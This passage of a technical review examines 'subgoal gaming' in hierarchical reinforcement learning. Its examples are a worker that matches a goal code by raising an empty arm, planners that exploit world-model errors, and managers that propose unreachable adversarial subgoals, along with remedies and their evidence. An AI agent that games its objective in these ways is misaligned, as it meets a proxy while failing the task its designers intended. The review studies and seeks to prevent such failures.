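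The remedy was a third training loss, based on inverse dynamics. A small network receives the codes of two consecutive states and predicts the action that led from the first to the second. If both codes describe only the room, the network can only guess an average action. With actions scaled to a variance of 1, its error can't fall below about 1. Zhang and colleagues gave this loss a weight of 100 at level 1, so a collapsed encoder incurs a penalty of about 100. Even a version of SIGReg that pools the frames of each clip would add less than 1 at the weight they used.

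With this loss, a one-level model reached a fidelity of about 31 per cent in one set of runs, and adding a second level raised the score further in the main comparison. Both losses were necessary. Models with the inverse-dynamics loss but without SIGReg still collapsed, and their planning did worse than keeping the arm still.

As another remedy, Zhang and colleagues tried a term that rewards the code for changing over time, which needs no record of the actions. It kept the model sensitive to actions, but no version's plans did clearly better than staying still. The term doesn't distinguish changes caused by the arm's movement from those caused by a passing shadow.

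The inverse-dynamics loss trains the encoder to keep information that reveals the action, which is usually information about the robot's own body. In the arm-and-cup example, the change in x shows exactly how far the arm moved, so an encoder that gives the cup a weight of 0 can satisfy this loss perfectly. The other losses may still preserve information about the cup.

Experiments with moving dots, which Vlad Sobal and colleagues published in 2022, support that concern. According to the H-JEPA appendix, their inverse-dynamics model located the action-controlled dot with an error of 0.035. For a stationary dot, which is like a cup on a table that the robot has not yet touched, the error was 0.272, slightly worse than the chance level of 0.235.

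The DROID scores could not have revealed such an omission, because fidelity tracks only the arm. A plan that traces the human path but closes the gripper beside the cup would score 100 per cent. Zhang and colleagues checked the measure on Cube, where they could see whether the arm grasped the object. Every attempt below a certain fidelity failed, as did most attempts above it. In some settings, flat and hierarchical planners had the same fidelity but opposite grasping results. The repair clearly restored information about the arm to the goal space, but it is unknown whether it also restored information about the objects.

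### Subgoals in a shared space

*Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* introduced HWM, an earlier system from an overlapping team, in April 2026. HWM uses one encoder for both levels and trains a second model to predict further ahead in the same space, so the upper level discards no additional information when it sets subgoals. The lower level minimises the sum of absolute differences from the subgoal instead of the squared distance.

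In 50 attempts on a real robot arm, a flat planner never picked up a cup and put it where a goal image showed it. HWM succeeded in 70 per cent of attempts. To fetch the cup, the arm must first move away from its final position, which increases the distance to the goal image. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* attributes the flat planner's failure to shortcuts that reduce this distance immediately. Those shortcuts sound very like raising the empty arm, but the paper doesn't give the distance at the end of the failed attempts, so the result doesn't establish gaming.

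A further test shows that the encoder was adequate for this task. With the same encoder and distance, the flat planner succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts when the experimenters gave it a picture of the moment of grasping as an intermediate subgoal. HWM's remaining failures came mainly from misjudged depth and near misses. The paper suggests that HWM's coarse subgoals may lose details needed for precise control.

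HWM also had the old problem of unreachable subgoals. With macro-actions of fewer than four numbers, the upper level often failed to find a valid plan. When macro-actions had many more numbers, it found valid plans, but the lower level struggled to reach their subgoals. Four numbers worked best on the robot arm. The planner also keeps each number between the 2nd and 98th percentiles of its training values, which keeps the search in regions covered by the training data. H-JEPA's simulated tasks use the same limits.

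*FF-JEPA* (Masip, Swinnen and colleagues, June 2026) removes the upper level's search. Instead, the upper level learns from successful demonstrations to predict what the scene should look like 25 steps later, and it needs no goal image. On 75-step Push-T tasks, this method succeeded 91.8 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent for a flat planner. HWM succeeded 61 per cent of the time on tasks of the same length, but the two results are only loosely comparable because the trials chose their goals differently and used different encoders.

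Masip and colleagues examined the failures by decoding the subgoals into pictures. In one common type, the subgoal looked right but the agent drifted away, in one case out of bounds, and never returned. They suspect that the agent had started too far from its position in the subgoal. In other failures, the subgoal was of poor quality or left out the agent. A planner could match a subgoal with no agent in it by driving the agent out of view, which would be gaming a flawed subgoal. But the subgoal looked correct in the out-of-bounds case they illustrate, and they give no distances for either type of failure.

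### Low predicted cost and poor control

The best evidence that these planners exploit errors in their models comes from WARP-JEPA, published in November 2026. Li and colleagues froze 30 H-JEPA models and replaced most of the gradient search with trained networks that propose plans. The frozen model scores the proposals, and the planner picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. The networks learned partly by lowering that cost and partly by imitating recorded actions, which discourages plans unlike anything in the data.

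The table compares planning methods for the upper level of a two-level Push-T model. The cost is the median predicted squared distance to the goal on recorded segments, and the success rates cover 350 tasks.

| Upper-level plan | Predicted cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| The actions in the recording | 215.0 | – |
| Gradient search | 16.9 | 39.4% |
| Best of 32 proposals | 73.7 | 51.1% |
| The same proposals after five gradient steps | 23.2 | 50.6% |

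The model gave the recorded actions a cost of 215. If the goals were later frames of the same recordings, as they were in training, those actions did lead to the goal, and an accurate model would have given them a cost near 0. The model was therefore badly wrong about what real actions do over this distance. Gradient search found other actions with a far lower predicted cost. On average, the first macro-action it found was slightly further from the recorded one than a plan of doing nothing was.

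Success rates did not track predicted cost. The comparison between gradient search and the proposals is imperfect, because the lower level also changed, and the six-point gap on the first 150 tasks could have been due to chance. The last two rows give a cleaner comparison, in which five steps of gradient search cut the predicted cost by more than two thirds but did not change the success rate. Li and colleagues conclude that further optimisation mainly exploits the model's errors.

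That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Several different pushes can bring a block to the same place, so a plan that differs from the recording is not necessarily wrong, and frequent replanning may correct small mistakes whichever plan the robot starts with. Encoding the states that the robot reached after each plan would show how much of the predicted improvement was real. Even if little of it was, the error would be in the prediction rather than the goal space, so this would be related to subgoal gaming but not an example of it.

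The same experiments show that a poor score can be due in large part to the planner's search. With every encoder unchanged, the new planner raised three-level H-JEPA's success rate in the ant maze from 58.7 to 80.7 per cent, and the two-level success rate on Cube from 48.0 to between 74.0 and 80.7 per cent.

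## Tests of changing what the worker is paid for and which subgoals are allowed

In a hierarchy with a trained worker, a designer can leave the encoder unchanged, as in the new H-JEPA planner, and either reward the worker for something other than closeness in the goal space or limit which subgoals the manager may set.

### Adding the task reward

Vezhnevets and colleagues trained the worker in FeUdal Networks to maximise R + αG, where R is the return from the game, G is the return from following goals and α is a weight. The game's reward doesn't pass through the encoder, so this sum can reward lifting the cup even if the cup has a weight of 0 in the code.

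How well task reward protects against gaming depends on α and on when the reward arrives. In the arm-and-cup example, with a weight of 0.1 on the cup and ten steps per subgoal, a worker that stops to grip the cup loses 1.8 units of subgoal reward. If the environment gives a reward of 1 for lifting the cup within those ten steps, gripping is worthwhile as long as α is below 0.55. Vezhnevets and colleagues gave the worker a discount factor of 0.95 in their main set of Atari tests, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.08 if it arrives 50 steps later. Gripping would then be worthwhile only if α were below about 0.04. Task reward therefore offers the least protection when rewards are rare, which is when a hierarchy is most useful.

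Each agent in the trials had a random α between 0 and 1. Final scores tended to be higher with a large α in Gravitar and Amidar, while in some other games the best value was below 1. These results are only scores, so they don't show whether a large α led any worker to game its goals.

Hafner and colleagues object that giving the worker access to the task reward makes the manager's benefit unclear, since the worker might learn the task by itself. In a FeUdal Networks experiment that partly addresses this objection, Vezhnevets and colleagues kept the same network but removed the reward for following goals and trained the manager's output through the worker's actions. This version did significantly worse, so the full system's advantage did not come from its network and the task reward alone. However, the experiment changed the manager's training as well as the worker's reward.

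Hafner and colleagues also tested a version of Director that added the task return to the worker's objective, at half the weight of the goal return. Without this addition, Director learned a wide range of Atari games and control tasks but performed somewhat worse than DreamerV2, the one-level agent it was built on. Adding the task reward closed the gap. They suggest that the worker could then fill in details that the manager's goals were too coarse to specify. Gaming could also explain part of the original gap, but this can't be checked from the published curves, which show only the task return.

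Director's manager often chose goals that were hard to fake. In Pong, it set goals with a higher number on the score display, which the worker could produce only by winning points. In Crafter, a survival game, it set goals with higher counts of wood and stone in the inventory. A manager that learns from the task return can evidently find such goals without any change to the worker's reward, provided the learned goal representation includes the display. In a third game, the worker reached the balloons in its goal images but did not match the wall textures around them. This is the same kind of partial match as raising an empty arm, but it did no harm because the textures didn't matter to the task.

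### Paying for the manager's estimate of progress

Li, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Advantage-Based Auxiliary Rewards*, replaced closeness with the manager's own estimate of how much the agent's prospects had improved. Their method, HAAR, gives the worker this reward at each of the k steps between two decisions:

r = (1/k) × [R + γV(s′) − V(s)]

Here R is the task reward from those k steps, V is the manager's expected return from a state, and s and s′ are the states at the start and end of the interval. The bracketed expression estimates the manager's advantage.

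Suppose the manager's value function V assigns 10 to the lifted cup and 0 to both the starting scene and the raised empty arm. With k = 10 and no discounting, the worker gets a reward of 1 per step for lifting the cup and none for raising the empty arm. The cup's weight in a code no longer matters, as long as V depends correctly on the cup.

The formula still provides some protection when V is wrong. If V mistakenly gives the raised empty arm a value of 10, the worker gains 10 by raising the arm but loses 10 when it moves on to a state with a value of 0. Over a whole episode these errors cancel, leaving the task return minus a constant. Li and colleagues note the similarity to potential-based reward shaping, an older technique that adds rewards of this cancelling form to speed up learning. With a distance reward, by contrast, the worker keeps whatever it earned near the goal.

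The cancellation is exact only if both levels discount the future at the same rate. HAAR's manager used a factor of 0.99 per decision, and its worker used 0.99 per step. The worker's factor compounds to 0.90 over 10 steps and 0.37 over 100, so about 9 per cent of a false gain remains when k is 10 and about 63 per cent when k is 100. In the ant tasks, k fell from 100 to 10 during training, so the worker had more to gain from errors early on, when the manager's estimates were probably worst.

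Li and colleagues prove that improving the worker on this reward also improves the whole agent's return. The proof requires that each update improves its own level's objective, that only one level changes at a time, and that both discount factors are close to 1. In practice they updated both levels together, which on Ant Maze reached the same final success rate as alternating updates about twice as fast.

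The trials used simulated ants and swimmers that could sense walls and goals but not their own coordinates. A comparison method started with the same pre-trained skills but kept them frozen. Over five runs, HAAR learned faster and performed better by the end of training on all three tasks, reaching nearly 100 per cent success in the swimmer's maze within 200 rounds. HIRO and Hierarchical Actor-Critic did no better than a one-level agent in Ant Maze, but they were not given the position measurements that HIRO is known to depend on. The trials are good evidence that adapting the skills helps, but they don't compare the advantage reward with a working distance reward.

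HAAR's manager also chooses one of six numbered skills instead of a state to reach. This leaves no subgoal reward to game, but it also means a person can't read the manager's choice as a destination. The worker senses only its own body, so it couldn't detect whether a cup was in its gripper. Splitting the reward equally also gives a bad step as much reward as each good step around it.

### Rewarding the manager for goals the worker can reach

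*Inter-Level Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Kreidieh, Berseth and colleagues, 2019) changes the manager's reward rather than the worker's. The manager maximises the task return plus λ times the worker's subgoal return, so it is rewarded for choosing goals that the current worker can reach. Training passes the worker's results back through the goal, which indicates how a small change in the goal would have affected the worker's reward.

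On Ant Gather, the best average return was 4.10 with this term and 3.04 without it, over ten seeds. On a simulated highway, where the agent controls some of the cars and tries to reduce congestion, the figures were 4,546 and 3,852. The subgoal return rose as well. The weights were small, from 0.005 to 0.02 depending on the task, and larger ones slowed or stopped training.

When Kreidieh and colleagues varied λ on Ant Gather, small values increased the worker's subgoal reward without noticeably changing the task return. This doesn't establish gaming, because the worker may have become better at reaching goals that didn't help the task.

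With a poor encoder, the extra term could lead the manager to choose subgoals that the worker games. In the arm-and-cup example, the worker earns −13.3 with the literal subgoal (5, 0.5), which it games, and −33.5 with the exaggerated subgoal (5, 3), which makes it lift the cup, so adding the worker's reward to the manager's favors the literal subgoal. If lifting the cup is worth 1 unit of task return, the manager will choose the exaggerated subgoal only if the weight λ is below 0.05. The weights in the trials are all below this, but the threshold depends on the units of the task reward and the goal space.

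### Replacing distance with a learned value

*HIQL* (Park, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023) trains both levels from one learned value function, using only recorded data. Ignoring discounting, the value V(s, g) is minus the estimated number of steps from state s to goal g.

1. The agent learns V from recorded sequences of states.
2. The manager learns to imitate the states that came k steps later in the recordings, giving more weight to those that increased V for the final goal.
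3. The worker learns to imitate recorded actions, giving more weight to those that increased V for the subgoal.

If V accurately measures temporal distance, gripping the cup raises V and lifting the empty arm lowers it, so the worker will favour recordings in which the arm grips first.

Nearby subgoals also make errors in V less damaging. Park and colleagues analyse an agent on a line whose value estimates contain random errors proportional to distance. By their formula, if the goal is 100 steps away and the typical error is 10 per cent, a one-level agent has a 44 per cent chance of stepping the wrong way. With subgoals ten steps away, the chance is at most 16 per cent. The analysis assumes that errors for different states are independent, but they acknowledge that this may not hold for a smooth neural network.

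### What the HIQL proof covers

HIQL takes its goal code φ(g) from a middle layer of the value network. Park and colleagues prove that this code is sufficient for choosing actions if the environment is deterministic and the network represents the best possible value exactly. Two goals with the same code must then have the same value from every state, so they share the same best next state and the same action that leads there.

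This doesn't contradict Hyeon and colleagues' number line, where goals at 6 and 8 shared a code, because that code recorded each goal's distance from the agent's current position, 7. A code that depends only on the goal must also give the right value from position 0, where the distances are 6 and 8, so it can't merge the two goals.

In their experiments, however, Park and colleagues used φ(g, s), which also depends on the current state, because it performed better. This version can represent the value perfectly by encoding only the distance to the goal, which is 1 for both goals when the agent is at 7. The proof therefore doesn't apply to the version they tested, where aliasing is possible even with a perfect value function.

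Park and colleagues compared subgoals in the learned code with full-state subgoals. The scores are averages over eight seeds, on a scale from 0 to 100. The ant maze rows differ in maze size and in the recorded data.

| Task | Learned code | Full state |
|---|---|---|
| Ant maze, large, diverse data | 88.2 | 87.3 |
| Ant maze, ultra, diverse data | 52.9 | 52.6 |
| Ant maze, ultra, play data | 39.2 | 56.0 |
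| Kitchen, partial data | 65.0 | 46.3 |
| Kitchen, mixed data | 67.7 | 36.8 |
| CALVIN, a set of robot-arm tasks | 43.8 | 23.4 |

The learned code helped in the tasks that required moving objects, and its clearest loss was in a maze. This is the opposite of what one would expect if the code had often omitted the kettle or the microwave. But a full state is also harder for the manager to predict when a scene contains many objects, so the gain may have little to do with which information the code kept. The CALVIN scores also varied widely between seeds.

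### Where the errors go

HIQL doesn't reward its worker for closeness between codes, but the worker's training still depends on a learned value function, V. An error in V can mislead the worker, just as an encoder that omits a cup can. Imitation provides some protection because the worker learns only from recorded actions and can't search for new ways to raise V. However, this also prevents the agent from discovering and correcting its errors through practice.

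Chance can cause errors in V because HIQL learns V without using actions, so it can't separate the effect of an action from luck. If a robot throws the cup at the shelf and one throw in ten lands there, V may be as high as if a single throw would reliably work. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to overestimate values in environments with randomness.

Kang, Kim and Oh (2026), in *Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, mapped the values that an ordinary network learned with HIQL's value objective in a large ant maze. The network systematically overvalued places that were close to the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. A worker guided by these values would have a reason to stand against the wall, just like a worker rewarded for reducing straight-line distance. This is the best evidence that replacing distance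 with a learned value can move the exploitable error without removing it, though the map shows only the values, not a worker exploiting them.

The shape of the network made a difference. When Kang and colleagues kept the training objective but used a network whose output must obey the triangle inequality, the values leaked through walls much less. That network tended to do worse than an ordinary one on robot-arm tasks, so they designed another, with

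V(s, g) = −|φ₁(s) − φ₂(g)|

where φ₁ and φ₂ are separate encoders. This is again a straight-line distance in a learned space, but training fits it to the number of steps between states. Their full method also penalises large jumps in value between consecutive states. It achieved the best results on 20 of 22 datasets, with eight seeds each.

*Offline RL with Hierarchical Action Chunking* (Jawaid, 2026), another successor, restores the reward for arrival. The worker has its own value function and receives a reward of −1 at every step until it reaches the subgoal's code. If the program recognises arrival by comparing codes, an empty arm with the same code as the lifted cup counts as having arrived. The worker also plans several actions at a time and carries them out without checking the state in between, which shortens the chain of estimates through which errors accumulate. Jawaid reports the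 best overall score among the methods compared, with the largest gains in long mazes. His bound on the accumulated error assumes that each update adds a limited amount, and he presents it as intuition rather than a guarantee. The bound covers errors in the values but not the omission of an object from a code.

### Unreachable subgoals that look close

A manager can also exploit a learned value. In *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Imagined Subgoals*, Chane-Sane, Schmid and Laptev (2021) trained an upper level to propose a subgoal halfway between the current state and the goal. It does this by minimising the longer of two estimated distances, from the current state to the subgoal and from the subgoal to the goal.

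If the real path takes 40 steps, the best real halfway point is 20 steps from each end. But the value network also produces estimates for states that can't exist, such as a robot with its legs inside its body. If it estimates that such a state is three steps from each end, the upper level will prefer that state to the real halfway point. Chane-Sane and colleagues call these "adversarial states". This is the reverse of subgoal gaming, because the upper level does well on its own measure by choosing a state that the lower level can never reach.

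Their remedy restricts subgoals by training the upper level to imitate states from the agent's stored experience, with more weight on the better halfway points. In a U-shaped ant maze, they measured the distance between each proposed subgoal and the midpoint of a path planned with knowledge of the maze. Without the restriction, the proposals drifted far from these midpoints and the agent didn't solve the maze. With the restriction, the proposals moved closer during training and the agent succeeded. The learning curves average four runs with different random seeds, each a million steps long.

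The agent never has to reach its subgoals. Training keeps its policy for a distant goal close to the actions it would take towards the halfway point, and after training it acts without subgoals. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an upper level can exploit a value function, but it doesn't test a worker that is rewarded for reaching its subgoals.

Restricting the manager's subgoals to visited states would not stop a worker from leaving the cup behind. Once the robot has lifted the cup by chance, (5, 0.5) is the code of a visited state, and the empty arm still comes within 0.5 of it. The restriction could make the problem worse by forbidding exaggerated subgoals such as (5, 3), which make the worker lift the cup but don't match any visited state.

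### Subgoals within reach and with predictable results

HRAC requires subgoals to lie within a fixed number of steps of the current state. This can stop a worker from gaming a subgoal by standing against a thin wall, because a subgoal just beyond the wall may be too many steps away for the manager to set. However, HRAC relies on a learned estimate of which states are within reach. If that estimate underestimates the number of steps needed to get around the wall, the manager could still set that subgoal.

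The worker may not reliably reach a subgoal even when it is within reach. *S3* trains a network to predict the distribution of states in which the worker will end up, given the current state and the subgoal. The manager loses reward when that distribution is widely spread. *S3* adds this penalty to HRAC and compares the result with HRAC alone and HIRO, all with subgoals in the measured state. The table shows success rates after 5 million steps, averaged over five seeds.

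| Method | Ant Maze | Ant Push | Ant Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3 | 0.827 | 0.186 | 0.374 |
| HRAC | 0.832 | 0.180 | 0.000 |
| HIRO | 0.790 | 0.134 | 0.059 |

Only Ant Fall shows a clear difference. On Ant Push, HRAC's mean success rate and its standard error are both 0.180, which is what five runs would produce if one succeeded 90 per cent of the time and the other four never did. The paper attributes the gain on Ant Fall to the precision the task requires, since a slightly misplaced block can make the chasm impossible to cross.

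A predictable result can still be the wrong one. Suppose a worker that tries to lift the cup to 5 drops it in one attempt out of five. The cup's final height then has a variance of 4, compared with 0 for a worker that always leaves the cup on the table. The penalty therefore falls on the subgoal that produces lifting rather than the one the worker games. *S3* applies the penalty in the cancelling form that HAAR resembles, and argues that this leaves the manager's best policy unchanged. Even so, the penalty could discourage lifting early in training, before the manager has learned the value of lifting the cup. In a learned goal space that ignored the cup, both subgoals would seem equally predictable.

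### Checking arrival with a separate measurement

None of these remedies uses a measurement that the encoder did not produce to check whether the worker has reached its subgoal. No published trial appears to have rewarded a worker for closeness in a learned space while also requiring a separate sensor to confirm its arrival.

Several experiments come close to testing these changes. In Dayan and Hinton's maze and in the TextCraft game, a program checked the agent's real location or inventory, but neither system used a learned distance that could need correcting. SMORL closed its loophole with a second test of each object's identity, but the same network supplied the codes for both tests. Protopapa and colleagues' shoe-packing robot benefited from a classifier, but the classifier was a learned network and the robot had no manager setting subgoals.

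In the example of the arm and the cup, a sensor in the gripper would be enough to make lifting the better choice. With a weight of 0.1 on the cup, this would take a single bonus of more than 1.8 for raising a loaded gripper. The worker could still earn the bonus by lifting some other object. The designer would also have to know in advance that the load matters, and one reason for learning a goal space was to avoid having the designer choose what matters.

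A person could do the checking instead. Director can turn its goals back into pictures, which Hafner and colleagues suggest people could use to audit failures or monitor the agent. If the goal picture showed a cup on the shelf, an observer who compared it with the camera's view at the end of each interval would notice that the cup was still on the table. If the world model no longer represented the cup, the picture would omit it too, and the observer would have to know that it belonged there.
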